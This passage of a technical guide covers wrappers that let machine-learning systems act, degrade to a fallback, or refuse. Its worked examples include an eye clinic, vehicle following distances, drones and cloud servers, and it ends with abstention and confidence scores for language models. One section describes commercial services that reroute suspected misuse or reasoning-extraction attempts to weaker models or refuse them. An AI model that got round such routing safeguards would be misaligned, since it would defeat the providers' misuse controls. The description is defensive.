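refuse if r + 0.084g > 0.60

The wrapper degrades between the acting and refusal boundaries. When g is zero, these boundaries equal the old thresholds of 0.933 and 0.40. Doubt about the domain moves the refusal boundary three times as fast as the acting boundary, because the cost of a review depends less on r than the cost of acting does.

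### What a second score adds in experiments

Franc and colleagues first tested the rule on artificial data for which they knew r and g exactly. They required each method to accept at least 70% of in-domain inputs and at most 20% of outside ones. No cut-off on r alone met both requirements. Among the methods that did, g alone had the highest error rate, even though it is the best possible detector of outside inputs. With g alone, 15.7% of the accepted in-domain inputs were misclassified, compared with 13.3% for the best combination.

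The gains on real images were much smaller. For a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the error rate among accepted in-domain images was 0.676% with the highest class probability as the score, 0.665% with a nearest-neighbour distance and 0.652% with both. The outside images in this test came from a similar 100-class set. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) also reports that two scores beat one on all its datasets, with much larger gains over the highest probability when the outside images look very different from the training images.

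A better detector of out-of-domain inputs can make a wrapper worse. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain that an outlier benchmark rewards a high score for every in-domain picture, including those the model gets wrong, whereas a wrapper needs low scores for those pictures. Energy scores did better than the highest probability on such a benchmark largely because they gave wrong in-domain outputs scores closer to those of right ones.

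Their alternative, called SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), starts from the chance of error that the model's probability implies and increases it when a second score is unusually low. With their recommended settings, and the highest probability as the first score,

adjusted chance of error = (1 − highest probability) × (1 + e^−(z + 3))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the second score lies above its in-domain average. If the model's probability implies a 3% chance of error, SIRC leaves that almost unchanged for an average picture. The figure rises to 6% when the second score is three standard deviations below average, and to 25% at five. One such second score, the residual, measures how much of a picture's features falls outside the main pattern of the training features.

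Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on a 200-class image set, on which the network had a 19% error rate, and on nine sets of out-of-domain images. For each score, they set the cut-off so that 95% of correct in-domain outputs passed.

| Score | Wrong in-domain outputs accepted | Outside images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
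| ViM (energy plus residual) | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC, highest probability and residual | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.0% | 30.1% |

SIRC stopped more outside images without accepting noticeably more in-domain errors. The best version still let through 30% of the outside images and more than half of the in-domain errors. On the hardest set, which contained objects similar to the 200 known classes, it accepted 58.9% of outside images, barely fewer than the 59.7% accepted using the highest probability alone.

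Multiplying the two signals limits the damage from a poor second score. On frames from bowel examinations, the residual did worse than random guessing. ViM, which adds the residual to energy, accepted 44.6% of those frames, compared with 14.2% for energy alone. SIRC, which multiplies the residual with entropy, accepted 18.1%, compared with 17.6% for entropy alone.

Multiplying can let a very confident output pass even when the input is very strange. If the model reports a probability of 0.9999, the second score must fall 9.5 standard deviations below average before SIRC's adjusted chance of error reaches the clinic's limit of 0.067. SIRC could therefore accept an unseen disease that the tool confidently calls healthy, which a domain check should catch.

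Narasimhan and colleagues compared SIRC with an additive rule that used the same residual score. They measured the error rate among accepted inputs over a range of rejection rates, weighting each accepted out-of-domain image three times as heavily as an in-domain error.

| Known classes | Outside images | Highest probability | SIRC | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | House numbers | 0.318 | 0.270 | 0.204 |
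| 100 | Textures | 0.350 | 0.355 | 0.461 |
| 1,000 | Faces | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | Textures | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.252 |

The additive rule was clearly better on house numbers and faces, but worse than the plain probability on textures. Its theoretical advantage depends on the second score being close to the true likelihood ratio. A builder who can't test that on realistic outside inputs should prefer a combination that does little harm when the second score is wrong.

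### Estimating the outside term

The likelihood ratio is hard to estimate because it depends on inputs that the builder hasn't seen. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved that no method can reliably learn the best joint rule from in-domain data alone without assumptions about the distributions. Roughly, two clinics could have the same validation pictures but receive different out-of-domain pictures, and a method that sees only the validation pictures must produce the same rule for both.

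They address this by recording the inputs that arrive in service, without labelling them, and training a second classifier to separate recorded inputs from validated ones. The classifier's output gives an estimate of g. Narasimhan and colleagues developed a similar method that also estimates what share of the recorded inputs is in the domain, using a few inputs known to be in it.

This works best for obvious outsiders. Suppose the clinic trains the second classifier on equal numbers of validated and recorded pictures, and 5% of the recorded ones come from outside. The odds that a picture came from the recorded set are 0.95 + 0.05g, which gives these probabilities:

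| Likelihood ratio g | Probability that the picture came from the recorded set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48.7% |
| 1.5 | 50.6% |
| 4.75 | 54.3% |
| 200 | 91.6% |

In the two-action example, the clinic refuses any picture with g above 4.75, however confident the tool is. Less than six percentage points in the second classifier's output therefore separate a picture whose domain is not in doubt from one that is certain to be refused. A classifier fitted to a few thousand pictures can easily be wrong by that much. The classifier should identify pictures with g = 200, but separate gates already catch those.

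Recorded inputs also help only if they resemble what arrives later. Narasimhan and colleagues compared eleven methods in tests with 100 known classes. When the outside images at test time came from different sets than the recorded outside images, their method based on recorded inputs was best in only three of ten comparisons. When both came from the same sets, it was best in five of seven, even though only 10% of the recorded images were from outside.

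### Comparing right outputs with wrong ones

*Know When to Abstain* starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about choosing between two hypotheses, and doesn't estimate a separate distribution for inputs outside the domain. Its two hypotheses are that the output is right and that it is wrong, whether or not the input is in the domain. The best score is the input's likelihood among inputs the model gets right, divided by its likelihood among those it gets wrong. For any given share of right outputs withheld, this score lets through the fewest wrong ones.

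To approximate this ratio, the method divides labelled training examples into those the model got right and those it got wrong. It then measures how much closer a new input is to the first group than to the second. It can use Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distances, and it works best when the builder adds the margin.

The paper reports tests of these scores on ImageNet photographs mixed with sketches, distorted pictures and other variations of the same objects. The two models were CLIP, which matches pictures to text labels, and EVA. The figures are error rates among accepted outputs, averaged over all levels of coverage.

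| Score | CLIP | EVA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| SIRC | 14.8% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary nearest-neighbour distance | 9.8% | 5.6% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, right against wrong | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Margin | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Right-against-wrong distance plus margin | 5.0% | 4.0% |

Also using the wrong outputs made the distance score much better, but most of the improvement over the highest probability came from the margin, which needs no stored examples. The gains were smaller still on Amazon reviews, where the average error rate was 13.9% for the highest probability and 13.6% for the best combination. The method also needs a fair number of labels. With about one labelled image per class, adding the nearest-neighbour distance improved CLIP's result on ordinary ImageNet photographs only from 4.83% to 4.81%, compared with 3.98% when all the labels were used.

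SIRC's poor result with CLIP shows that its caution doesn't carry over to every model. Xia and Bouganis designed it for inputs that belong to none of the known classes, but a sketch of a known object still belongs to one.

The right-against-wrong distance can't replace a domain check either. The nearest-neighbour version compares the logarithms of two distances, and these logarithms are almost equal when the input is far from all the training examples. The score then approaches zero, which is evidence for neither hypothesis, and a large margin could still put the input above the cut-off.

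### A decision table

Most builders can't plot a reliable boundary between acting and degrading, but they can sort inputs into bands. This table uses the clinic's figures to show the action with the lowest expected cost in each band, and that cost. High, middle and low confidence are represented by 0.97, 0.75 and 0.30. The chance that an input is outside the domain is zero for in-domain inputs, 10% for borderline ones and 50% for those the learned check marks as out.

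| | In the domain | Borderline | Out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Act (0.6) | Degrade (2.2) | Refuse (4.0) |
| Middle confidence | Degrade (2.3) | Degrade (3.2) | Refuse (4.0) |
| Low confidence | Refuse (4.0) | Refuse (4.0) | Refuse (4.0) |

The wrapper differs from gates in series mainly when the domain check is borderline and confidence is high, in which case it degrades instead of acting. At a confidence of 0.97, acting has the lowest expected loss until the chance that the input is outside the domain reaches about 6%, and refusing has the lowest above 26%. At a confidence of 0.75, refusing has the lowest expected loss once that chance reaches 18%.

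The right-hand column depends on how often the reviewer misses the tool's errors. If the reviewer misses fewer than 15% of them on unfamiliar pictures, a review has a lower expected loss than a refusal, even for a picture that is certainly outside the domain, so the wrapper should degrade. The log should always keep both scores, because their sum doesn't show whether the picture was unfamiliar or the tool had low confidence in its answer.

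### Choosing a veto, a penalty or both

A hard veto suits conditions that a written rule can decide. If the validation study excluded children, a child's picture has an in-domain likelihood of zero and g is infinite. The joint rules of Franc and of Narasimhan and their colleagues both refuse such an input at any confidence, so the veto is a special case of the best rule. A veto also makes sense where a wrong action could cause harm that nobody is willing to quantify.

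A soft penalty suits a learned score that rises gradually, such as a distance from the training data. To set its weight, the builder needs realistic outside examples and a reasonable estimate of how common they are. In the two-action example, the picture with r = 0.15 and g = 1.5 scores 0.162 if 1% of inputs come from outside, and the clinic should act on it. If 20% do, it scores 0.45, so a weight set for one clinic may be badly wrong for another.

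Since the distribution of out-of-domain inputs is rarely known, a mixture is the safest default. The wrapper refuses any input that breaks a written rule or has an extreme learned score. Less extreme scores fall in a borderline band, where the wrapper never acts, however high the confidence. The builder can set the edges of this band, like the false-alarm rate, from in-domain pictures alone.

Suppose the band contains the most unusual 5% of in-domain pictures, about 48 a day. Reviewing an average in-domain picture costs only 0.1 more than acting on it, so the band costs the clinic about 5 units a day. Sending an outside picture to review instead of letting the tool act on it saves 8 units (20 − 12). The band therefore breaks even if it diverts about six outside pictures every ten days, provided the reviewer has time for the extra work. Once the clinic has collected enough outside pictures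 to estimate a weight, it can replace the band with a penalty, but it must then certify the combined rule on fresh labelled cases.

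## Designing the degraded state

When the eye clinic's wrapper degrades, a reviewer reads the picture. This fallback would not work for a car travelling at 70 km/h, because nobody could study a camera frame before the car reached whatever was in it. Other systems need other fallbacks, most of which belong to one of seven kinds.

| Fallback | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default value | The wrapper replaces the output with a fixed value that is safe in the worst conditions | A lorry assumes that the lorry ahead can brake as hard as tyres allow |
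| Simpler or older model | A program with fewer abilities and better-known behaviour decides | A data centre goes back to its engineers' hand-written repair rules |
| Less specific answer | The wrapper reports a broader category | "Malignant tumour" instead of one subtype |
| Set of possible answers | The wrapper lists the answers that remain likely | Two drug names that both fit a smudged prescription |
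| Request for more information | The wrapper obtains another input and runs the model again | The clinic retakes a blurred picture |
| Human reviewer | A person decides | The clinic's reviewer |
| Slower or safer mode | The system keeps working within tighter limits | A car slows down until it can identify an object |

A wrapper can use several of these in turn. SE-ML recommends a cascade from the most capable option to the most reliable, for example a large model, then a smaller one, then hand-written rules, then a person. It also suggests falling back when an output breaks a known constraint, for example when a value is physically impossible, which requires no confidence score.

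### Trading detail for certainty

*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) describes a brain scan for which a model assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three malignant subtypes. An ordinary wrapper would withhold the answer, even though these probabilities imply a 99% chance that the tumour is malignant. The paper's method reports "malignant".

The method needs a tree of categories, with the model's classes at the bottom and broader groups above them. It first corrects the probabilities by temperature scaling. It then climbs the tree from the most likely class, adding up the probabilities of the classes in each group it reaches, and stops when a group's total reaches the threshold.

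Suppose the clinic had a tool that graded the disease as none, mild, moderate or severe, with the last two grouped as "needs treatment". For one picture, the tool gives these grades 1%, 3%, 52% and 44%. "Moderate", at 52%, is below the clinic's threshold of 93.3%, but "needs treatment" totals 96%, so the wrapper can report that instead. The clinic's present tool can't do this because its only broader category, "healthy or diseased", covers both of its answers.

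A wrapper could be right every time by always answering with the top of the tree, so Goren and colleagues also score how specific an answer is. They extend the word coverage to mean

coverage of an answer = 1 − log(classes within the answer) ÷ log(all classes)

A single class scores 1 and the top of the tree scores 0. "Needs treatment" covers two of the four grades, so it scores 0.5. The score depends only on the number of classes covered, so the broader answer scores lower even if moderate and severe disease lead to the same appointment and the patient loses nothing.

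With climbing, raising the threshold can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, because any group that contains a right answer is also right. Goren and colleagues compared climbing with all-or-nothing rejection on 1,115 image classifiers, using the area under the curve of error rate against coverage. Climbing reduced that area by 14.9% on average, while a rule that picks the most specific sufficiently probable category anywhere in the tree reduced it by 6.9%.

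The method sets the threshold by finding, for each labelled case, the lowest value that would have made the answer right, then sorting these values in ascending order. With 5,000 cases and a target accuracy of 95%, it uses the 4,751st value. Accuracy on test pictures was very close to the targets, but answers lost a lot of detail when the target was high.

| Target accuracy | Mean coverage |
|---|---|
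| 90% | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.40 |
| 99.5% | 0.26 |

A less specific answer suits hard cases inside the domain. It can't replace the domain check, because a general enough answer will pass any confidence threshold, even for an out-of-domain input such as a photograph of an apple.

Groups also fail when the likely answers lie in different branches. If a skin tool gives 50% to melanoma and 46% to a harmless mole, climbing the tree may end at "skin lesion". A set-valued answer would instead list classes in order of probability until their total probability reaches the threshold, here melanoma and mole. Goren and colleagues argue that the groups in a tree are easier to interpret than arbitrary sets. Sets also don't work for a program that expects one value, though a doctor can use a list of two.

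### Four patterns for a doubtful measurement

Sometimes another program needs a number from the model immediately. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem in vehicles that follow each other closely. The following vehicle must keep enough distance to stop if the leader brakes hard. The gap must be larger when the leader's tyres grip the road better, because the leader can then stop sooner.

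If grip, measured by the friction coefficient, sets the limit on braking, the leader's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by 2 × 9.81 × the coefficient. At 70 km/h that is 17.5 metres with a coefficient of 1.1, which the study takes as the physical maximum, and 23.2 metres with 0.83. A follower that can safely assume 0.83 can therefore drive 5.7 metres closer than one that assumes the worst case of 1.1. Underestimating the coefficient is the dangerous error, because the leader could then stop in a shorter distance than the follower expects.

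The four patterns come from two design choices: how much uncertainty information the model outputs and whether the acceptable risk changes with the situation.

| The model supplies | Fixed risk limit | Limit depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
| One value and the chance that it is too low | Uncertainty supervisor | Adaptive uncertainty supervisor |
| A chance of being too low for every possible value | Safety margin selector | Adaptive safety margin selector |

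Suppose the model estimates a coefficient of 0.64 on a wet road, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the risk limit is one in a million. (These estimates are invented.)

- **The uncertainty supervisor** receives one value, to which the model has already added a set margin of, say, 0.15. The chance that the true coefficient exceeds 0.79 is about 9 in 100,000. That is over the limit, so the supervisor discards the value and substitutes 1.1.
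- **The adaptive uncertainty supervisor** works in the same way but relaxes the limit when the situation is less dangerous. If a driver is watching and the limit is one in 100,000, it still rejects 0.79, but it would accept a value with a risk of five in a million.
- **The safety margin selector** looks for the lowest coefficient that meets the limit, which is 0.83. It keeps most of the benefit of the estimate where the supervisor loses all of it.
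- **The adaptive safety margin selector** does this with the relaxed limit and chooses 0.81 when a driver is watching.

The supervisor has a sharp boundary between acting and degrading. With a selector, the service gets gradually weaker as the estimate gets worse.

Groß and colleagues simulated pairs of vehicles driving at equal speeds of 60 to 80 km/h, on roads from dry asphalt to ice. A driver supervised half the time. The limits were one in 100,000 with supervision and one in a million without. They ran the simulation with both a fast automatic reaction time and a human-like one.

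| Average gap required | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Always assume the worst | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| One uncertainty estimate for all conditions | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

The best pattern shortens the gap by 4.3 metres at either reaction time, or 29% of the shorter gap and 13% of the longer one. Replacing the supervisor with a selector saves about 2 metres, and adapting the limit saves only about 0.3 metres. A builder who has to choose should therefore pass along the full distribution before working on situation-dependent limits. The ISO 26262 road-vehicle standard also warns against dividing situations so finely that the safety requirements become inappropriately low.

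The gain depends on a precise model. With a coefficient of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, neither a supervisor nor a selector did better than assuming the worst case. If several inputs are uncertain, the risk limit has to be divided among them, which makes each handler stricter. Combining the uncertainties first and applying one handler to the final distance wastes less of the limit, but the distance calculation then has to handle distributions.

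The simulation compares the patterns fairly, but it does not show that real lorries could drive 4 metres closer, because the simulated wrapper was given the correct uncertainty. Supporting a failure rate below one in a million at 95% confidence would take about three million independent cases without an error. The weather frequencies add up to 465 days a year, so they can serve only as relative weights.

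### Keeping an escape route open

A vehicle can always fall back on a default number, but a drone that loses its vision above a busy road may have nowhere safe to land. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) address this by restricting what the robot does while everything still works.

They first define a recovery set, a set of conditions in which the robot can stay safe without the failed component. For example, a drone that has landed in a field needs no obstacle detector. The controller then repeats three steps.

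1. **Plan twice.** One plan continues the mission. The other reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only sensors that don't depend on the vision model.
2. **Make the first moves match.** Both plans must begin with the same move, so the robot never makes a move that has no escape plan behind it.
3. **Move and check.** If the monitor then raises an alarm, the robot carries out the rest of the escape plan. Otherwise it plans again.

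In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip where landing was unsafe. The controller slowed the drone before the strip and let it cross only after finding a plan for landing on the far side. A comparison controller, which looked for an escape only after the vision had failed, crash-landed on the strip. In another simulation, a controller with no fallback plan crashed when the vision failed during landing. The drone tests used a perfect monitor, so they show the value of planning ahead but don't test failure detection.

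Sinha and colleagues tested detection with a simulated aircraft that used a camera to stay on the runway while taxiing. The vision model had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and rain or snow could begin during a run. The fallback was to brake to a stop, which required measuring only the aircraft's speed. They calibrated the alarm on 100 recorded runs and tested it on 900 more. With a 10% limit on the risk of failure, no aircraft left the runway. In over 80% of the runs where the aircraft stopped, it would have failed had it continued.

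Like the certificates for a cut-off, this guarantee no longer holds if conditions change. For a 5% risk limit, the recorded runs must also include at least 19 in which the vision failed. With fewer, the monitor has to raise the alarm every time.

### Returning to an older policy

*DEOXYS* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a fallback in use at Microsoft. When a cloud server stops responding, the system chooses between rebooting it and moving its virtual machines to another server. A model predicts the difference in downtime between the two actions, with a confidence interval.

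Deoxys returns to the older hand-written policy when two conditions hold together. The interval must be more than 15 units wide, and the predicted difference must be less than 1 unit. (Microsoft does not disclose the length of a unit.) The following cases show why the rule uses both:

| Predicted difference | Interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 to 11 | Older policy |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Model, since either action costs about the same |
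| 5 | −5 to 15 | Model, since its action is still the better bet |

About 2.3% of requests meet both conditions. In a separate randomised test, turning on the fallback reduced interruptions by 18.1% and left downtime about the same. That is a large effect for so few requests, and chance could easily explain much of it if the separate test was similar in size to the main trial. Deoxys handled 802 failures in the main trial, and 2.3% of those is only 18.

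In the main trial, Deoxys had 53% less downtime and 49.5% fewer interruptions than the older policy. A policy that is much worse on average can still be a reasonable fallback for the few cases where the model's output doesn't help choose an action.

Deoxys also requests more information. Before the model runs, an agent collects diagnostic data from the unresponsive server. If the data show an uncorrectable error, the agent moves the virtual machines immediately. Otherwise, it waits a while in case the server recovers. This left only 55% of failures for the model or the older policy to decide.

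### Services that switch to a weaker model

Some commercial language models now have all three states. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that automatic checks run on every request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Most requests get an ordinary answer. A request that looks like offensive hacking goes to the less capable Opus 4.8, and an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning gets no answer. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered.

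OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. For some requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI also lets the user choose between waiting for extra safety checks and retrying with a faster model that may be less capable.

These services show that the routing works at scale, but they route on signs of possible misuse, which are different from the signals in a three-state wrapper. The weaker model is a safer fallback for them because it can do less harm, even though it is no more likely to be right. In the clinic, a less capable model would misread more pictures.

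Some users routinely get the degraded state. Anthropic tells people who use its Fable 5 and 5.1 models for cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates, and does not recommend those models for professional biology research. Switching models also complicates evaluation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the service refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, addresses the switching by recording which model produced each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

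### Four tests for a fallback

**The fallback must work on the inputs that reach it.** These are harder than average, so overall accuracy is a poor guide. Suppose the clinic's wrapper degrades 100 of the 950 in-domain pictures, and the tool is right on 60 of them. Suppose also that an older model is right on 90% of the 950, but 45 of its 95 errors fall among those 100. It is then right on only 55 of them, so switching to it would add five errors. A builder should test each candidate fallback on stored cases that the wrapper would have degraded.

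**The fallback must not fail for the same reason as the model.** An older model that reads the same blurred picture doesn't help much, and two models trained on the same adults may both misread a child's eye. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing the escape plan to use only sensors that still work when the vision fails. A fallback can also fail when too many cases reach it at once. If a clinic replaces its camera, every picture may fail the domain check on the same morning and go to the same reviewer.

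**The fallback must arrive in time.** Zhang and colleagues rule out a full investigation of each server failure because it can take hours or days while customers wait. The builder should set a deadline for the fallback and decide what happens when it passes. OpenAI advises developers to pause ambiguous or high-risk changes for human approval, and to block the change ("fail closed") if no reviewer is available. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes the equivalent case for an overloaded fallback model, where the service returns a refusal that names the model to retry. The clinic could likewise turn a picture still unread at closing time into a refusal, so that the patient learns about it that day.

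**People must use the fallback regularly.** SE-ML considers an untested fallback that starts up under pressure worse than no fallback, and recommends testing and version-controlling it like the main model. The connection to the fallback needs testing too. Bricken and colleagues warn that retry buttons and similar features often build their own requests, which can silently omit the fallback setting.

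A builder can keep a fallback in use by sending it a small random share of ordinary cases. Microsoft did something similar during its trial, when it set aside one small group of servers that always rebooted and another that always moved their virtual machines. At the clinic, sending 2% of the pictures on which the wrapper would act to the fallback would mean about 13 reviews a day. The clinic would learn whether the fallback works and how long it takes, but few of these pictures would be hard, so the reviews can't replace the test on degraded cases.

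### Entering and leaving the state

The clinic's wrapper judges each picture separately, so a degraded state doesn't carry over from one picture to the next. A system that drives a car or holds a conversation runs continuously, and a score that hovers near the threshold can make it switch back and forth between states. The usual remedy is hysteresis, setting a stricter condition for leaving a state than for entering it. A thermostat, for example, might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

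Suppose a car has the same costs as the clinic and enters the degraded state when its score falls below 0.933. Under the stricter rule, it returns to normal only after three scores in a row of at least 0.96.

| Score | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | act | degrade | act | degrade | act | degrade | act | act | act | act |
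| Stricter exit | act | degrade | degrade | degrade | degrade | degrade | degrade | degrade | degrade | act |

The stricter rule cuts switches from six to two. It also puts the system in the degraded state at five moments when acting would have had a lower expected loss, which adds 1.7 to the total expected loss. The rule is worthwhile if each of the four avoided switches would have added more than about 0.43, for example because a driver has to take the wheel and hand it back.

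Where possible, the exit rule should also check that the original cause has gone, because three good scores from the same stretch of road are not independent evidence. A car that degraded because of a dirty lens can return to normal once the lens has been cleaned and passes a sharpness test.

Some systems never return to normal operation on their own. Under Sinha and colleagues' method, a robot that has started its escape plan cannot resume the mission, because their guarantee doesn't cover a return. This is reasonable for a drone that has landed, since somebody can inspect it, but it would be a poor rule for a car that stopped on a motorway after a false alarm.

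In a conversation, the cause of a refusal often remains because the flagged text stays in the history. Bricken and colleagues note that resending the same request to the same model only triggers another refusal, so they advise staying on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic does this by default in its apps and lets users switch back manually. It also suggests editing the earlier message to remove the cause. The drawback of staying on the fallback model is that later, harmless questions also go to the weaker model.

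The builder must also decide how much of the system the degraded state covers. When several Claude agents work together, only the agent that received the refusal moves to the weaker model. OpenAI's checks at first affected whole accounts, and the company planned to move to checks on single requests in most cases. A narrower scope limits the damage from a false alarm but can miss a pattern visible only across many requests.

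Repeated entry into the degraded state is evidence that the fallback isn't working. Deoxys counts how often each server has failed in the past ten days. If a server has failed more than ten times, Deoxys moves its virtual machines whatever the model recommends, takes the server out of use and requests a human investigation. About 8% of requests trigger this rule, and in 13% of those cases the model had recommended another reboot. Zhang and colleagues later found that more than 96% of the servers in that 13% were prone to errors that a reboot would not have corrected.

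## Wrapping language models and agents

Several of the methods described so far need changes before they work on a large language model, because the model replies to text with text and can give any answer, whereas the eye clinic's tool can give only two. Suppose the clinic adds an assistant built on such a model to answer patients' typed questions from the clinic's leaflets. The assistant can also book appointments with a tool call, a structured instruction that other software carries out.

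### What changes when the output is text

A correct answer can take many forms. If a patient asks whether she can drive home after her eye drops, "no", "not for several hours" and "ask someone to collect you" may all be right. Even the labels that mark answers right or wrong are therefore uncertain. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, graded short answers by matching them exactly against lists of accepted ones, and then had a person review 150 responses with help from ChatGPT. The reviewer judged 40 of the 62 responses that the matching program had marked wrong to be correct. The sample wasn't random, so it doesn't give the program's error rate, but a score calibrated on such labels will inherit their mistakes.

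Free text has no fixed list of classes, so a wrapper can't use the highest class probability or the margin between the top two classes. A long answer can also be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so a single score for the whole answer doesn't identify which part to withhold.

A tool call is partly a classification, because the tool's name comes from a fixed list, but its arguments, such as the date of an appointment, are free text. The wrapper has to intercept a proposed call before it is executed, because a booking takes effect as soon as the software carries it out, whereas a doubtful sentence can wait for a reviewer.

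Inputs outside the assistant's domain are also harder to detect. The clinic can reject a photograph whose file header names the wrong camera, but an out-of-domain question, such as one about a child's eyes, arrives as ordinary text, and the assistant will usually write a fluent reply.

A language model can decline to answer on its own, and the wrapper has to recognise when it does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models with a prompt that told them when to abstain. The models declared an abstention in the first sentence of 12.7% of replies. Another 7.7% of replies amounted to abstentions but did not open with a declaration, so a wrapper that searched the first sentence for "I don't know" would have passed them on as answers.

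### Lack of knowledge and policy

A model may decline because it lacks the answer or because its makers trained it not to help with that kind of request. The wrapper should log these cases separately. A policy refusal is no evidence about whether the answer would have been right, so counting it as low confidence distorts both the coverage figures and any calibration fitted to them.

The next step also depends on whether the assistant can't answer or won't. If it can't find whether a patient may drive, a nurse or a second search of the leaflets may provide the answer. If it declines to give the fatal dose of a drug, the wrapper should not keep trying other models until one answers, though it may need to alert a person quickly. The commercial services that switch suspicious requests to a weaker model are also applying a policy.

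The easiest way to keep the two apart is to require a different fixed reply for each. Terven and colleagues told their model to write exactly "IDK" when it abstained, which a program can detect reliably. The remaining experiments in this section concern questions that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, or that nobody could answer as written.

### Domain checks for questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises, subjective interpretations or outdated information. Most of these are faults in the question, so a domain check can look for them before the model answers. For example, the answer to "Can I drive after my appointment?" depends on which eye drops the patient will receive, and the question doesn't include that detail.

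The 20 language models tested often answered anyway. Larger models did little better, and further training in step-by-step reasoning worsened abstention by 24% on average, even in maths and science, where that training is supposed to help. A follow-up, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models carry internal information about whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't. This is encouraging for a wrapper, which can try to read that information directly.

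*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that when models answered questions that didn't specify what they referred to, 52.0% of the answers were wrong. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. For the clinic, a separate check for missing details would be safer than relying on the assistant to ask.

If an assistant works from documents, the builder can define its domain as the questions those documents answer. Before the model runs, the wrapper can check whether the search found a relevant passage and, if not, refuse or pass the question to staff. After the model runs, the wrapper can check whether the passage supports each claim in the answer. This second check isn't strictly a domain check, because it looks at the output, but it catches answers that go beyond the documents.

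Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) use a related test to evaluate models in *HalluHard*. They ask for a citation beside every factual claim, and an automatic judge searches the web for evidence. Their 950 starting questions cover legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Each question begins a conversation of several turns, because early errors can lead to later ones. A claim can still be wrong if the document supporting it is out of date, so the clinic's leaflets need expiry dates, just as the tool's validation does.

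### Confidence scores for generated text

| Score | How the wrapper obtains it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Average the log-probabilities of the pieces of text (tokens) in the answer | Divides the probability among wordings |
| Agreement among samples | Generate several answers and count how many match | Misses a mistake that every sample repeats |
| Semantic entropy | Group the samples by meaning and measure the spread | The same |
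| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | Usually too high |
| P(True) | Show the model its answer and read the probability of "true" | Needs recalibration |
| Correctness probe | Fit a small classifier to the model's internal activity | Needs labelled answers |
| Separate verifier | Train a second model to judge answers | Needs labels and another model run |

Suppose a patient asks an assistant whether they can drive, and the assistant would write "no" with probability 0.30, "not for several hours" with 0.25, "ask someone to collect you" with 0.20 and "yes, that's fine" with 0.25. The most likely wording has a probability of only 0.30, but the first three answers all tell the patient not to drive, and their combined probability is 0.75.

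Semantic entropy instead measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. The wrapper generates, say, ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. It then multiplies each group's share of the answers by the share's natural logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. If the groups contain seven, two and one answers, the entropy is 0.80, and if all ten agree it is zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article about a research paper of the same name, describes an error this method would catch. When asked for the title of one researcher's dissertation, a widely used chatbot gave three different answers, all wrong.

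An entropy check would not catch a wrong title that the chatbot repeated every time. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied this failure in four small models, using one set of general-knowledge questions and two sets of medical or biomedical questions. Many of Qwen3's answers had almost zero entropy, and some of those were wrong. A correctness probe often gave these wrong answers a higher risk than right answers with similarly low entropy.

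Neither score was always better. On the general-knowledge questions, the chance that a wrong answer received a worse score than a right one was:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

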